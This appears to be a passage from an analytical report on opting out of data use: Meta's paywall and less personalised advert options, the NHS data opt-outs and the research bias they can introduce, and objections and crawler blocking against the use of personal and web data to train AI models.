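The focus groups in *I will never pay for this* (2025) discussed mock-ups of cookie paywalls. Several participants said they would accept tracking. One thought tracking was almost impossible to avoid and saw no point in paying three or four euros a month to try. Others said the price mattered, or that they would pay if they needed the content badly enough. The same consideration could lead one person to pay and another to accept tracking. The second most common theme was refusing to pay for any site.

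Focus groups can show how people reason, but they can't measure what share of people accept tracking, pay or leave, and people may behave differently when they are in a hurry to read something. A publisher's records can also mislead, because visitors who leave make no choice. Suppose 100 people reach a paywall, and 60 leave, 39 accept tracking and one pays. The publisher can report that 97.5% of those who chose accepted tracking, although only 39 of the 100 visitors did. A useful study would have to count the people who left and use several browsers. *To Be or Not to Be (in the EU)* (2024) notes that the browser can affect whether a visitor sees a paywall.

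*Thou Shalt Not Reject* (2023), which measured these paywalls across the web, warns that they could create two classes of user, those who can afford to avoid tracking and those who give up their data instead. That would skew the data further towards poorer people, who already asked for less money for theirs in Lin and Strulov-Shlain's experiment.

### What refusers lose

Lamb reports Meta's early figures on the less personalised option. People closed adverts for reasons such as irrelevance or repetition nearly nine times as often. Less personalised adverts also brought 70% fewer conversions (actions the advertiser wants, such as purchases) on Meta's own apps and 61% fewer elsewhere. Lamb says small businesses suffered most because they rely on adverts that ask for an immediate response.

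These figures probably overstate the effect of the missing data. Lamb does not say how often people closed adverts to begin with, and nine times the original rate could still be low. He also does not say whether Meta allowed for differences between the people who chose the option and everyone else. People who dislike adverts are more likely to choose it, and they would probably have clicked less anyway. Some users may also have been reacting to the ad breaks.

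Refusing tracking can affect people's income as well as the adverts they see. BEUC quotes a warning on Meta's screens that people who choose the less personalised option will have a limited ability to advertise and earn money from adverts. A shop owner who refuses for personal reasons may therefore lose a sales channel.

The service refusers get varies more widely across Meta's other products. People who refuse to let Facebook Gaming use their Facebook data can play only single-player games. Those who refuse for Facebook Dating can't use it at all. Meta promises Dating users that they will not come across their Facebook friends there, and says it can't keep that promise if some of those friends have withheld their data. This is a privacy externality, since one person's refusal would expose others who had agreed. Meta's explanation is plausible, but it might still be able to offer a version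 that lets refusers name the people they want to avoid.

People who do not want Messenger linked to their Facebook account have to open a new account, which at first came without their old conversations or contacts. After discussions with the Commission, Meta added a tool that copies their contacts to the new account once. Messages from those contacts now go straight to the inbox instead of a folder for requests. The refusers' data stayed separate after these changes, so much of the earlier inconvenience was avoidable and came from how Meta had built the alternative.

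### A penalty or a price

BEUC regards the worse service as a penalty. It argues that consent under the GDPR must be freely given, and that it is hardly freely given if refusing brings interruptions and warnings. Lamb regards the worse service as a consequence of withholding the data that funds it. He says Meta deserves fair compensation, and that the Commission is forcing it to give away a less profitable product.

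BEUC and Meta disagree most sharply over the ad breaks. BEUC points out that missing data does not make the breaks necessary. Meta answers that they keep the option valuable enough to advertisers for Meta to offer it free. Both can be true. The law is said to allow lower quality that follows directly from the missing data, so the dispute depends on whether lost revenue counts as such a consequence. The legal commentary suggests that the Commission may accept the breaks, because the Commission objected to the subscription fee as a condition of access and not as a loss of quality. In that case a gatekeeper could not charge refusers a fee but could make them sit through ad breaks.

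A regulator could test Lamb's claim by comparing what refusers pay with the revenue lost when they refuse. Let *r* be the monthly revenue from a user who sees personalised adverts, and *l* the revenue from the same user with less personalised ones. A fee that only replaces lost revenue would be *r* for a version without adverts and *r* − *l* for the less personalised version. Suppose *r* is €6 and advertisers cut what they pay in proportion to the fall in conversions. Then *l* is between €1.80 and €2.34, and the loss, *r* − *l*, is between €3.66 and €4.20. If the loss were the 52% that Johnson and colleagues found in the United States, it would be €3.12. Ad breaks would penalise refusers if they earned Meta more than the loss, and would replace only part of the lost revenue if they earned less.

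The subscription fee can be roughly compared with Meta's average advertising revenue per user. Meta earned $10.85 billion from advertising in Europe in the second quarter of 2026, the trade site PPC Land reported. A subscriber with one account on the web pays about €18 a quarter. At $1.00 to $1.20 to the euro, average revenue per user would equal that fee if Meta had 500 to 600 million users in the region. That is more than the population of the EU, although Meta's European region is larger than the EU, so the fee for one account probably does not exceed average revenue by much, if at all. A subscriber with both accounts pays about €30 a quarter, which would equal average revenue at 300 to 360 million users, so that fee may well exceed it.

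But Meta may lose more on each subscriber than the calculation implies, because advertisers would probably have paid more than average to reach people who can afford the fee. The price history also weakens the claim that the fee only reflects cost. A year after launch, Meta cut the fee by 40% in response to regulators. Revenue per user probably did not fall by 40% in that time, so at least one of the two prices did not match the revenue Meta lost.

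A researcher would have to vary the less personalised version at random to find out whether it is worse than it needs to be. *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) used random assignment on Alibaba, the Chinese shopping platform. The experiment covered 550,000 users and switched off personalised recommendations, according to CKGSB, the business school where Sun teaches. The users who lost their recommendations had not asked to lose them, which removes the selection problem in Meta's figures. But the experiment measured the effect of removing data from a system that engineers had designed around it. A service with time to rebuild could rely more on search terms and on what is popular, so its long-run loss might be smaller.

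Applying the same method at Meta would require three groups of users: one with personalised adverts, one with less personalised adverts, and one with less personalised adverts and ad breaks. Comparing the first two groups would measure the effect of the missing data, and comparing the last two would measure how much revenue and annoyance the breaks add. The Commission has said it will ask Meta for evidence on the new model's impact, and Meta could supply these comparisons without asking anyone to reveal more data.

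## Patients who withdraw their records from NHS research

England's National Health Service (NHS) lets patients stop researchers from using their medical records. Unlike Meta's users, patients who opt out pay no fee, and they get the same care as before. Any harm falls on other people, when researchers and planners use records that leave some patients out. These patients refused a use of their data rather than an automated decision, so they provide only indirect evidence about what happens when people opt out of automated decisions.

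### What patients can refuse

Since 25 May 2018, the NHS national data opt-out has let patients opt out of the use of their confidential information for research and planning. It does not cover the patient's own treatment, so a hospital doctor can still read the notes of someone who has opted out. Researchers can also use that person's records if the person has agreed to a particular study, if the data no longer identify them, or if the health secretary has granted an exemption, according to *Approval standards and guidelines* (2025), the UK Health Security Agency's rules for releasing data.

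The agency's staff choose the people a study needs and send their NHS numbers to a central service, which checks them against the list of people who have opted out and returns only the numbers of those who haven't. Researchers receive records only for the numbers returned, so the study includes nothing about a patient who has opted out, not even what doctors recorded before she did so. If the agency takes more than 20 days to release the data, it must run the check again, so the people in a study can change from one month to the next.

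A separate opt-out, which the NHS calls type 1, is held in the patient's record at her GP (family doctor) practice. It stops information from leaving the practice for anything other than direct care, according to NHS Digital's *Care Information Choices*. Some research datasets have excluded patients with a type 1 opt-out but included those with only the national one, so a patient who wants to keep her records out of all research may need both.

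### Opt-outs come in bursts

On 12 May 2021 the government launched General Practice Data for Planning and Research, a plan to gather the GP records of patients in England into one central database, with codes in place of names. Critics said the government had not been open enough about it, and campaigners urged people to opt out before a deadline of 23 June. Tazare, Henderson and colleagues (2024) found in *NHS national data opt-outs* that 1,339,862 people registered a national opt-out between the end of May and the end of June, and that the opt-out rate rose from 2.77% to 4.97% of patients registered with a GP.

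The opt-out rate reached 5.39% by November 2021 and has changed little since. It was 5.40% three years later, according to NHS England's *National Data Opt-Out*, and 5.62% on 31 May 2026, according to Understanding Patient Data's *UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker*.

The opt-outs that existed before 2021 had also followed a controversy. In 2014 many people objected to care.data, a scheme to combine GP and hospital records, which the NHS later withdrew. *Opt out rates over time* (2025), by medConfidential, which campaigns for medical confidentiality, reports that by May 2016 about 2.2% of patients had an opt-out of the kind that later became the national one. The rate was 2.8% in December 2018 and still 2.77% in May 2021. The NHS started collecting GP records in 2020 to deal with the pandemic, and medConfidential reports that opt-outs went down slightly. People opted out when they learned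 from a public controversy that they could and why they might want to, not simply because the NHS had begun a large new collection of data.

Few patients who withdraw their records opt back in. An opt-out stays in place until the patient changes it, even after the patient's death, so the opt-out rate jumps with each controversy and does not fall when the controversy ends.

People also used the opt-out they had heard of. The 2021 plan concerned GP records, but the NHS publicised the national opt-out and not the GP-held one. medConfidential calculates that national opt-outs more than doubled, while GP-held ones rose by only about a quarter, from 2.59% to 3.3% of patients. The GP-held increase in 2021 was probably smaller, because the 2.59% figure dates from 2016 and the rate had already reached 3.07% by December 2017, according to *The challenge of opt-outs from NHS data* (Piel and colleagues,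 2018).

### Who opted out

By the end of June 2021, 6.37% of people in their thirties had opted out, compared with 1.38% of children under ten and 2.77% of people aged 90 or over. The rate was 5.53% for women and 4.41% for men. The opt-out rate grew fastest among people in their forties, from 2.89% to 6.04% in a month.

Opt-out rates differed more between places. Tazare and colleagues compared clinical commissioning groups, the local bodies that planned NHS services at the time, and found rates from 2.31% in Doncaster to 11.35% in Oldham. Leicester's rate more than tripled in June 2021, while Blackpool's rose by 14%. Across 6,570 GP practices, they found no clear link between opt-out rates and the deprivation index for the practice's postcode. That index describes the neighbourhood around the surgery, so it could miss whether poorer patients within a practice opt out more or less often.

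Some of these differences may not reflect patients' decisions. Oldham's rate was already 10.1% in December 2018, and in some practices every patient had opted out (Lewis and Hardelid, 2020, *National data opt out programme*). A few GPs may have opted out everyone on their lists. medConfidential doubts this, because the number of opt-outs kept growing after the NHS wrote to people with an older opt-out in 2018 to tell them it had become a national one. But if patients had not known that they had opted out, most of them would probably have ignored the letter, as most families did in the South Australian vaccination trial.

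### The cost of having fewer records

If the patients who opted out were typical, the only loss would be statistical power, the probability that a study detects a real difference. Tazare and colleagues give the example of a rare cancer whose yearly rate rises from 1 to 1.22 cases per 100,000 adults. A study that follows 10 million adults for a year has 80% power to detect the increase. The power falls to 78% if 5% of them opt out at random, and to 71% if 20% do.

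Researchers can often make up for this kind of loss by collecting data for longer. Following 9.5 million people for a year and 19 days gives about as many person-years as following 10 million for a year. With 8 million people, it takes a year and three months. This doesn't help when the question is urgent or the group is small. Early in the pandemic, researchers studying whether children with learning disabilities were more likely to die of COVID-19 had very few deaths to work with, and every missing record made the answer less certain.

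### How opt-outs can create a false link

Worse, missing people can make two unrelated things look connected. Tazare and colleagues simulated 10 million people and randomly gave 10% of them anxiety and 1% a rare cancer. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of the cancer in people with and without anxiety, was 0.9996, where 1 means no link. When only one of the conditions influenced who opted out, the odds ratio stayed at about 1 but became less precise. When both did, a false association could appear.

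Suppose, for example, that 4% of people with neither anxiety nor cancer opt out, and that anxiety multiplies that share by 2.5 and cancer multiplies it by five.

| Group | People | Share who opt out | People left in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety and cancer | 10,000 | 50% | 5,000 |
| Anxiety only | 990,000 | 10% | 891,000 |
| Cancer only | 90,000 | 20% | 72,000 |
| Neither | 8,910,000 | 4% | 8,553,600 |

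Before anyone opts out, 1% of anxious people and 1% of everyone else have the cancer. Afterwards, the rate in the records is 0.56% among anxious people and 0.83% among everyone else. A researcher would find that the cancer is a third less common in anxious people, even though only 4.8% of the population has opted out.

The size of the error depends on the share of each group that stays:

observed odds ratio = true odds ratio × (stay with both × stay with neither) ÷ (stay with anxiety only × stay with cancer only)

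In the example this is 1 × (0.50 × 0.96) ÷ (0.90 × 0.80), or 0.67. If only cancer affected opting out, anxious and other cancer patients would leave at the same rate, the shares would cancel and the odds ratio would be correct. The records would still understate how common the cancer is, by the selection formula in the first section. (At one point Tazare and colleagues write that it is enough for either condition to affect opting out, but their own simulation shows that it takes both.)

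Even when both conditions affect opting out, the size of the error depends on how their effects combine. If the effects added up, 26% of people with both conditions would opt out, and the odds ratio would be a harmless 0.99. The error can also go the other way. Surveys suggest that people with mental health problems are more willing than others to share their records. If anxiety halved the chance of opting out while cancer still multiplied it by five, the odds ratio would be 1.10. Doctors might then monitor anxious patients for a cancer they are no more likely to get than anyone else.

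### Why researchers cannot measure the bias

To correct the odds ratio, a researcher would need to know what share of each of the four groups had stayed in the data. The NHS publishes opt-outs by age, sex and area, but not by illness. That information is in the records of the people who opted out, which researchers can't see.

The usual methods for missing data don't help much when patients opt out. Multiple imputation fills a gap in a patient's record from the rest of it, for example by estimating a missing weight from age, height and diagnoses, but an opt-out removes the whole record. Weighting requires a detailed breakdown of the people who left, which the NHS did not publish when Lewis and Hardelid wrote. NHS Digital's *National Data Opt-Out open data dashboard* now breaks down opt-outs by age and sex together, but weighting by those traits can't correct for differences in illness.

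Researchers can still work out the best and worst cases. Lewis and Hardelid did this for births of babies weighing under 1,500 grams in three areas with very different opt-out rates, assuming that mothers opted out as often as everyone else in the area. In the best case none of the missing births involved such a baby, and in the worst case all did.

| Area | Opt-out rate | Published rate | Best case | Worst case |
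|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradford City | 0.3% | 2.17% | 2.17% | 2.47% |
| Merton | 2.7% | 1.21% | 1.18% | 3.93% |
| Oldham | 10.1% | 1.22% | 1.10% | 11.2% |

Oldham had 3,195 births in the records, so an opt-out rate of 10.1% implies that about 358 are missing. If all 358 babies had been very small, which nobody would expect, the true rate of very small babies would have been nine times the published one. If the missing births had been twice as likely as the others to involve a very small baby, the true rate would have been 1.34%, which is close enough to the published rate for most purposes. Caesarean sections are much more common, and Oldham's published rate was 28.3%. The true rate would have been 25.5% if none of the missing births were caesareans and 35.6% if all of them were. These worst cases show that opt-outs could distort rates most for rare outcomes in places where many people opt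 out, but they don't show that the published rates are wrong.

### Comparing people who left with people who stayed

Testing directly whether people who opt out differ from other patients requires access to the records they withheld. Few studies have had that access, and most of those covered opt-in systems. Only two of the 15 studies that de Man and colleagues reviewed involved an opt-out. One was the South Australian trial, and the other was a Minnesota study in which 3.2% of 2,463 patients refused to let researchers review their records. Those who refused were more often over 60, but their health did not differ significantly from that of other patients. With only about 79 refusers, the study could have missed any difference that was not large.

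The opt-in studies in the review found more differences, which varied from study to study. In the Netherlands, patients on an epilepsy drug who did not consent had more chronic illness and took more other medicines than those who did. In a British study of anaemia, older people, women and people from deprived areas were less likely to consent, but having colorectal cancer made no difference to consent. In the New Zealand breast cancer register, patients left out of the data more often had metastatic disease, and 26% of them had not had surgery, compared with 4% of those who consented. A researcher who used only the consenting patients would overestimate the proportion of women who get surgery.

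*REPRESENT* (Bosmani, Carboni and colleagues, 2023), a newer and larger study, examined a Geneva hospital that wrote to 44,819 former inpatients to ask for consent. Only 10,299 signed. They were older and sicker than the 28,676 who received the letter and did not answer. Cancer was more common among the signers (7.6% against 4.2%), but dementia was less common (1.4% against 2.0%). We can learn little about England from this comparison, because people there who do nothing stay in the data. The 2,761 patients who actively refused resemble England's opt-outs, but the hospital's data protection policy kept the researchers from studying them.

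When a Dutch hospital moved from an opt-out to an opt-in system, 7.9% of its 101,437 patients refused and 26.8% did not answer, according to *From opt-out to opt-in consent for secondary use of medical data* (2024). Patients born in Morocco or Turkey were more likely than others to refuse. If they were also more likely to opt out under an opt-out system, the records would under-represent them even if few patients opted out overall.

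Whoever holds the records, unlike outside researchers, can compare patients who opt out with those who don't. In January 2017 NHS Digital, which then ran the NHS's national datasets, made this comparison for a year of hospital data. Piel and colleagues report that it found opt-outs were more common in some groups of patients. If the NHS published opt-out rates by diagnosis every year, researchers would have much of what they need to correct their results.

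### Whether opt-outs have done any harm

medConfidential argues that opt-outs have had no material effect on research and that warnings about them are always hypothetical. The cancer registry insisted that the national opt-out would destroy its data, the group says, and it did not. The NHS left people with GP-held opt-outs out of its pandemic dataset, and researchers who used it never announced that this had spoiled a result. Several research organisations now want to use that dataset more widely, which would make little sense if the missing patients had made it worthless.

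This is a good argument against the claim that a 5% opt-out rate ruins research in general, and the small loss of statistical power in the rare-cancer example supports it. It is weaker as an argument that opt-outs don't cause bias. A false link between anxiety and cancer would look the same in the records as a true one, so researchers would not know to report it. The lack of reports suggests that opt-outs have not caused errors large enough to contradict other evidence, but smaller errors, or errors about small groups, could easily have gone unnoticed.

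There is also one well-documented case of damage, involving OpenSAFELY, a platform set up during the pandemic on which researchers analyse GP records. It was at first allowed to use the records of people with GP-held opt-outs, but since June 2023 it has had to exclude them from new projects, according to OpenSAFELY's *Type One Opt Outs*. Identifying opt-outs was easy among current patients of the practices it covered, which use software from a company called TPP. But a patient who had moved to another practice might have opted out there, and her old record would not show it. OpenSAFELY couldn't check, because the NHS keeps no central record of GP-held opt-outs, as a parliamentary answer in Parallel Parliament's *Medical Records* confirms.

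In August 2024, to make sure it excluded patients with type 1 opt-outs, OpenSAFELY (2024) removed everyone who had left a TPP practice for a reason other than death. OpenSAFELY's *Interim measure to ensure we exclude type 1 opt outs* put their number at 6.1 million. If 3.3% of them had opted out, the same rate as among patients generally, the platform removed about 30 patients for each of the roughly 200,000 who had opted out. People who change practices also differ from people who don't, for instance because they have moved house. In October, OpenSAFELY (2024) told its users that the measure had caused "substantial difficulties" with how representative and useful the data were. Its steering group, which includes medConfidential, supported restoring the removed patients while still excluding current patients who had opted out.

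The harm in this case came from how the NHS stores refusals rather than from the refusals themselves, so the case only partly contradicts medConfidential. OpenSAFELY could help settle the wider question, because some of its older projects kept their access to the records of people with GP-held opt-outs. Running one of those analyses with and without these people would measure the bias directly.

### The dispute over Palantir

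The latest rise in opt-outs followed another controversy, over the Federated Data Platform, software that connects records held in different NHS systems, for example to schedule operations. In November 2023 NHS England gave the contract to a group of companies led by Palantir, an American data company. The government must decide by December 2026 whether to extend the contract beyond March 2027, and two parliamentary committees have recommended against an extension, according to Powell (2026), in *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*. Critics question, among other things, whether Palantir's activities fit NHS values.

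In August 2026 the health innovation minister, James Frith, wrote to MPs that mistrust of Palantir could make people less willing to share their data. He counted about 20,000 extra opt-outs when the government announced the platform in 2023 and about 60,000 in the four months before his letter (Stanciuc, 2026, *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt out*). He blamed the recent rise on media interest rather than anything the programme had done. But some of what the media reported was new. In 2026 it emerged that some outside contractors had access to identifiable information, although the privacy assessment that NHS England had shown to the National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of health data, limited access to NHS staff.

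Sixty thousand opt-outs raise the national rate by about 0.1 percentage points. In 2021, more than 20 times as many people opted out in a single month. (Frith put the rate before that surge below 1%, but it was 2.77% in the NHS data that Tazare and colleagues analysed.) The recent rise is still fast compared with the period from January 2024 to May 2026, when the rate rose by only 0.22 points.

Far more people say they might opt out than do so. Understanding Patient Data surveyed 1,279 British adults in May 2026, and a third remembered stories about Palantir. Of these, 41%, or about one in seven of everyone surveyed, said the stories made them more likely to opt out or stay opted out, while 29% said the stories did not. Roughly one patient in a thousand opted out over four months.

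People who opted out because of Palantir may not have got what they wanted. In June 2026 the National Data Guardian explained that the national opt-out did not apply to the Palantir platform, because the NHS was using it only to support care. On 28 July the National Data Guardian removed this passage from the statement, judging it outside the scope of the issue and possibly confusing. If the June explanation was right, a patient who opted out in protest withdrew her records from medical research, while the NHS went on using them in the platform. People can also object under data protection law, and about 44,000 had done so by the end of September, according to *Palantir NHS data platform* (Stanciuc, 2026). NHS England has said that it will respond.

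### People who think they have opted out

In the same survey, 27% of people believed they had opted out, almost five times the official rate. National and GP-held opt-outs together would cover only about 9% of patients even if nobody had both, so at least half of those who thought they had opted out were probably wrong. Women were less likely than men to say they had opted out, although the official figures show the reverse. Another 36% of respondents did not know they could opt out.

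Among survey respondents who thought they had opted out, 64% were confident that the NHS protects their data well, compared with 52% of all respondents. They were also more likely than average to support using patient data to develop digital tools.

Research organisations hope that a public awareness campaign would lower the opt-out rate. medConfidential expects the opposite, since people who wrongly believe they have opted out may do so once they learn the truth. The rate could then rise towards the roughly 20% who said in earlier polls that they had opted out. At 20%, the rare-cancer study's statistical power would fall to 71%, and biases could grow. But when the NHS in Salford wrote to nearly a quarter of a million patients more than a decade ago about combining their GP and hospital records, and asked whether they wanted to opt out, fewer than 0.2% did, according to Lewis and Hardelid.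 The scheme was local and had not become a national controversy, and patients who did nothing stayed in.

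## Objecting to the use of personal data to train AI models

On 27 May 2025 Meta began training its AI models on the public Facebook and Instagram posts of adults in Europe. Users could object, but as with NHS records, those who did nothing were included by default. Objectors were refusing a use of their data, not an automated decision, so the case gives only indirect evidence about opting out of such decisions. It also doesn't show how refusals affect a model. Nearly all the experiments on that question concern website owners who withhold their pages, not individuals who withhold their posts.

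### Objection and consent

The GDPR requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data. If the basis is consent, the company must ask first and can use data only from people who agree, so the system is opt-in. If the basis is "legitimate interest", the company does not have to ask, but it must have a legitimate purpose, need the data for it, and show that people's interests do not outweigh that purpose. People can object under Article 21, so the system is opt-out.

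An objection is weaker than a refusal of consent. A person can refuse consent without giving a reason, and the company then can't go ahead, but a person who objects has to give grounds relating to their own situation. The company may continue if it has compelling grounds that override theirs. The right to object is absolute only against direct marketing.

Meta lets people object without giving reasons, although the law would allow it to require them. Its form has a box for reasons, but Hamburg's data protection commissioner, in *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), tells users that they can leave it empty and that an objection takes effect once Meta confirms it. A company that required reasons could reject many of the same objections.

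### How Meta's opt-out survived in court

Meta told the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC), its lead regulator in the EU, about the plan in March 2024 and paused it that June after the DPC raised concerns. According to the *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), Meta then made the objection form easier to use, gave users more notice and took steps to remove identifying details from the data. Users could also keep their posts out of the training data by making them private.

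Some German authorities still wanted to stop the training. Shortly before it began, Hamburg's commissioner opened urgent proceedings to keep Germans' data out for at least three months, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reported. A consumer organisation in North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an injunction, which the court refused on 23 May. The court noted that Meta had announced the plan in 2024, had told users about their right to object, and would not start before the end of May, according to an article on the legal news site Mondaq. It found that Meta's interest prevailed even though the posts might include sensitive data or data about children. Germany's federal data protection commissioner called the decision "unbelievable", according to heise online's *Cologne ruling*. The ruling was preliminary and does not bind other courts.

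The chance to object helped Meta justify training without consent, so it matters whether users knew about it. The privacy group noyb, which was considering a class action against Meta, commissioned a survey of 1,000 Germans who used Facebook or Instagram at least once a month. noyb (2025) reports that 73% had heard of the training, but only 40% of Instagram users remembered the notification in the app and 39% of Facebook users remembered the email. noyb's slides, *Meta KI-Training* (2025), show that among people aged 16 to 30, 21% remembered the Facebook email and 40% remembered the Instagram notification. noyb (2025) presents the 21% as the share of this age group who remembered Meta informing them, although it covers only the email. Some people who used both services may have remembered only one of the messages, so the share who remembered neither may be below 60%.

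The survey also asked what people thought of the training.

| Group | Want Meta to use their data | Don't mind | Don't want it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7% | 27% | 66% |
| Men | 10% | 35% | 55% |
| Women | 4% | 20% | 76% |

If Meta had needed consent, it could have used data only from the 7% and any indifferent users who bothered to agree. Under legitimate interest, it could use data from everyone who did not object. Iceland's public information site, Ísland.is, told users that the processing would count as approved if they did not object. Legally, their silence was not approval, because Meta was not asking for it, but Meta could still use their posts.

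There seems to be no public count of objections. The DPC told Meta to report by October 2025 on how well its safeguards were working, and that report may include a count. The share of users who objected is probably far below 66%, because far fewer people opt out than say they might, as happened with NHS records during the dispute over Palantir.

### LinkedIn, and users outside Europe

LinkedIn told the DPC in March 2025 that it would train generative AI models on its European members' data from early November. The DPC again identified risks and recommended changes, according to the *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training* (2025). LinkedIn members can check and change their choice in their account settings, under an entry about data for improving generative AI, according to the consumer advice centre Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg. Meta's users fill in a form, wait for a confirmation, and repeat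 the process for every account they have not linked to the others. A year later, LinkedIn members can check their choice more easily than Meta's users, who may no longer have the confirmation email.

Neither route makes the service worse for people who refuse. Those who object to Meta's training can still use its chatbot. But Meta also trains on what people type to the chatbot, and Hamburg's commissioner says users can't object to that.

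Users elsewhere may have no form for objecting. In *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object*, Cole (2026) found options to object to Meta's use of her information for AI when she made her computer appear to be in London, but not when it appeared to be in the United States. In October 2026 Meta published new terms for business accounts, which let it train its products on content from websites linked to those accounts. After complaints, Meta deleted the word "train", limited the permission to advertising and business products, and postponed the start from 30 October to 20 November, according to Cole. Objecting may only partly protect a European shop owner, because the GDPR covers information about people, not companies.

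The EU may soon write the legitimate-interest route into the GDPR. On 21 October 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on a package of changes. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that a new Article 88bis would let companies develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interest, while keeping the balancing of interests and the Article 21 right to object. The European Commission had originally proposed an unconditional right to object, according to ICLE, a law and economics research centre. The Council appears to have dropped this in favour of the existing right, which requires people to give grounds and allows exceptions. noyb (2026) complains that the new article would add no real safeguards and would cover people who have never been customers of an AI company. These people would rarely know where to send an objection. The change is not yet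 law, and the European Parliament expects to agree its position in February 2027, Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*.

### What an objection does not reach

If a woman objects and her sister does not, Meta leaves the woman's posts out of later training, but it can still use the sister's public photos of her and whatever the sister writes about her. Hamburg's commissioner suggests asking the other person to object or to delete the content. This is a privacy externality, since the sister's inaction exposes the woman's data even though she objected.

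An objection also doesn't undo training that has already happened. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text and then slightly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. A large model has billions of them, and each one reflects many texts, so engineers can't find the part that came from one person's posts and delete it. They could train a new model without the posts, but no company would do that for each objection. Researchers are working on "unlearning" methods that need less computation than retraining, but Hamburg's commissioner judged in 2025 that no existing technology could remove the influence of training data. Under the Council's text, a company that finds health data or other sensitive information has to delete it, but if deletion is technically impossible, the company may instead keep the data out of the model's output and away from third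 parties.

An objection affects only later training, and advisers disagree about whether it always covers older posts. Hamburg's data protection commissioner tells users that an objection applies to future training, without making an exception for older posts. According to *Missed the meta AI deadline?*, a guide from the German university RPTU, North Rhine-Westphalia's consumer organisation advised that people who objected after 26 May 2025 could protect only what they published afterwards. On that reading, Meta could use a late objector's older posts to train every future model.

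### Websites that block crawlers

Website owners can refuse on a much larger scale. AI companies collect web text with crawlers, programs that visit pages and copy them. An owner can list unwelcome crawlers in a file called robots.txt, but this works only if the crawlers' operators choose to respect it.

EU copyright law gives such refusals some force. It allows text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the copyright owner has reserved that right. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) advised the EU's highest court on 3 November that applying this exception to AI training would not unreasonably prejudice rights holders. The court need not follow the opinion, which treated the training question as hypothetical in this case.

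Website owners began refusing to let their text be used for AI training soon after chatbots became popular. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) audited the websites behind several large training collections and found that, in about a year, owners had closed off roughly 5% of the text in C4, a widely used collection. For C4's most important and actively maintained sites, the figure was 28%. The overall figure was lower because C4 also contains many minor and neglected sites.

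In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) took FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and removed every site that was blocking any of about a dozen AI crawlers in January 2025. This cut the text by 8%. News, science and health sites accounted for most of the largest removals. The share is probably higher now, since many more sites had started blocking crawlers from mid-2023 onwards.

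Blocking does not fully remove an owner's words, for the same reason that the sister's photos stay in. Fan and colleagues searched for documents that shared a run of 50 tokens (words or parts of words) with pages from the *New York Times* website. Such documents made up 0.354% of the full collection and 0.267% after the newspaper's site and all other blocked sites were removed. Many of the remaining matches came from sites that had republished the newspaper's articles.

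### Training with and without the blocked sites

A disease rate is wrong if the records leave out people who differ from the rest, but a language model can still learn a fact if some of the pages that state it are removed. If 8% of pages are removed at random, a fact that appears on only one page has an 8% chance of being lost. The chance is 0.64% (0.08 × 0.08) for a fact on two pages and about 0.05% for a fact on three. The facts a model loses are therefore likely to be ones that appear in only one or two places, while common knowledge is likely to remain.

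Fan and colleagues tested this by training small language models from scratch. Each had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens, either from the full collection or from the one without blocked sites. Because both models were trained on the same amount of text, the comparison isolates the effect of losing particular sources. For a third model, they also removed 1,158 news publishers, about another 4% of the text, as if the whole news industry had refused.

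| Training text | Average score on ten general tests | Score on MMLU, a test of school and professional subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Full collection | 42.5% | 32.0% |
| Without blocked sites | 42.8% | 32.0% |
| Also without news publishers | 42.6% | 31.8% |

The two models scored almost the same on average, with the model trained without the blocked sites slightly ahead. Its lead comes entirely from one test, of pronoun puzzles with two possible answers, on which it scored 57.5% and the other model scored 52.2%. On the other nine tests, it trailed by an average of 0.3 points.

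These models were too weak for the tests to show much, though. One of the ten tests offers five answers to each question, so guessing would score 20%, and the two main models scored 20.8% and 20.2%. If a model can't answer a question even after training on all the text, removing some of it can't lower the score. The result is good evidence that refusals did not damage what a small model learns, but weaker evidence about the much larger models that companies sell. Fan and colleagues note that larger models memorise more, so they may lose more when text is removed.

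Even the full collection was incomplete because it came from Common Crawl, an archive that skips sites that block it at the time of each visit. Pages from sites that had always blocked the archive were missing from both versions, so the experiment could not measure their value.

The model trained without blocked sites did worse on some more specialised tests. It was noticeably weaker at recalling facts from tables and lists, and at rejecting claims altered to mislead it. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the loss of science, medical and news sites.

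Fan and colleagues also tested the effect of blocked sites from individual fields. They took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens that excluded all blocked sites and trained it on another 100 billion, with or without the blocked sites from one field. Adding the medical sites raised its score from 61.4% to 63.0% on questions from biomedical research papers, and from 44.5% to 46.9% on a set of public health and science claims. Adding news sites changed these scores by only 0.2 points. But adding mathematics and science sites raised the second score by 1.1 points, so part of the medical gain may be noise. In a shorter version, with 100 billion tokens in all, the medical sites lowered the first score by 0.4 points and raised the second by 0.6, although they report a noticeable gain on the wider set of factual questions that includes the second test.

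The blocked medical sites may have mattered more because they held more text. Nine of them held about 10 billion tokens, compared with about 1 billion on ten news sites and 1.4 billion on six mathematics and science sites. When a few large publishers dominate a field, a few refusals can remove a lot of text.

### Recent events and small languages

The experiment probably understates how much losing recent news would harm chatbots' answers. It removed old articles, which other sites had had years to copy or summarise, and adding the news sites back did not improve answers to questions based on Reuters reports. A report published this morning has few copies. Chatbots often fetch web pages when someone asks about recent events, so a publisher that blocks this fetching can affect the answers straight away. The case on which Szpunar advised was mainly about such fetching, which he concluded is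 an online use of the publisher's work that EU law can restrict.

Small languages are at risk because much of their text can come from a few sources. Suppose a collection of a trillion tokens includes 500 million in one small language, and a newspaper and a broadcaster supply 200 million of those. If both refuse, the collection shrinks by 0.02%, but the model loses 40% of its training text in that language. Fan and colleagues used an English collection, so their results can't show how that loss would affect the model.

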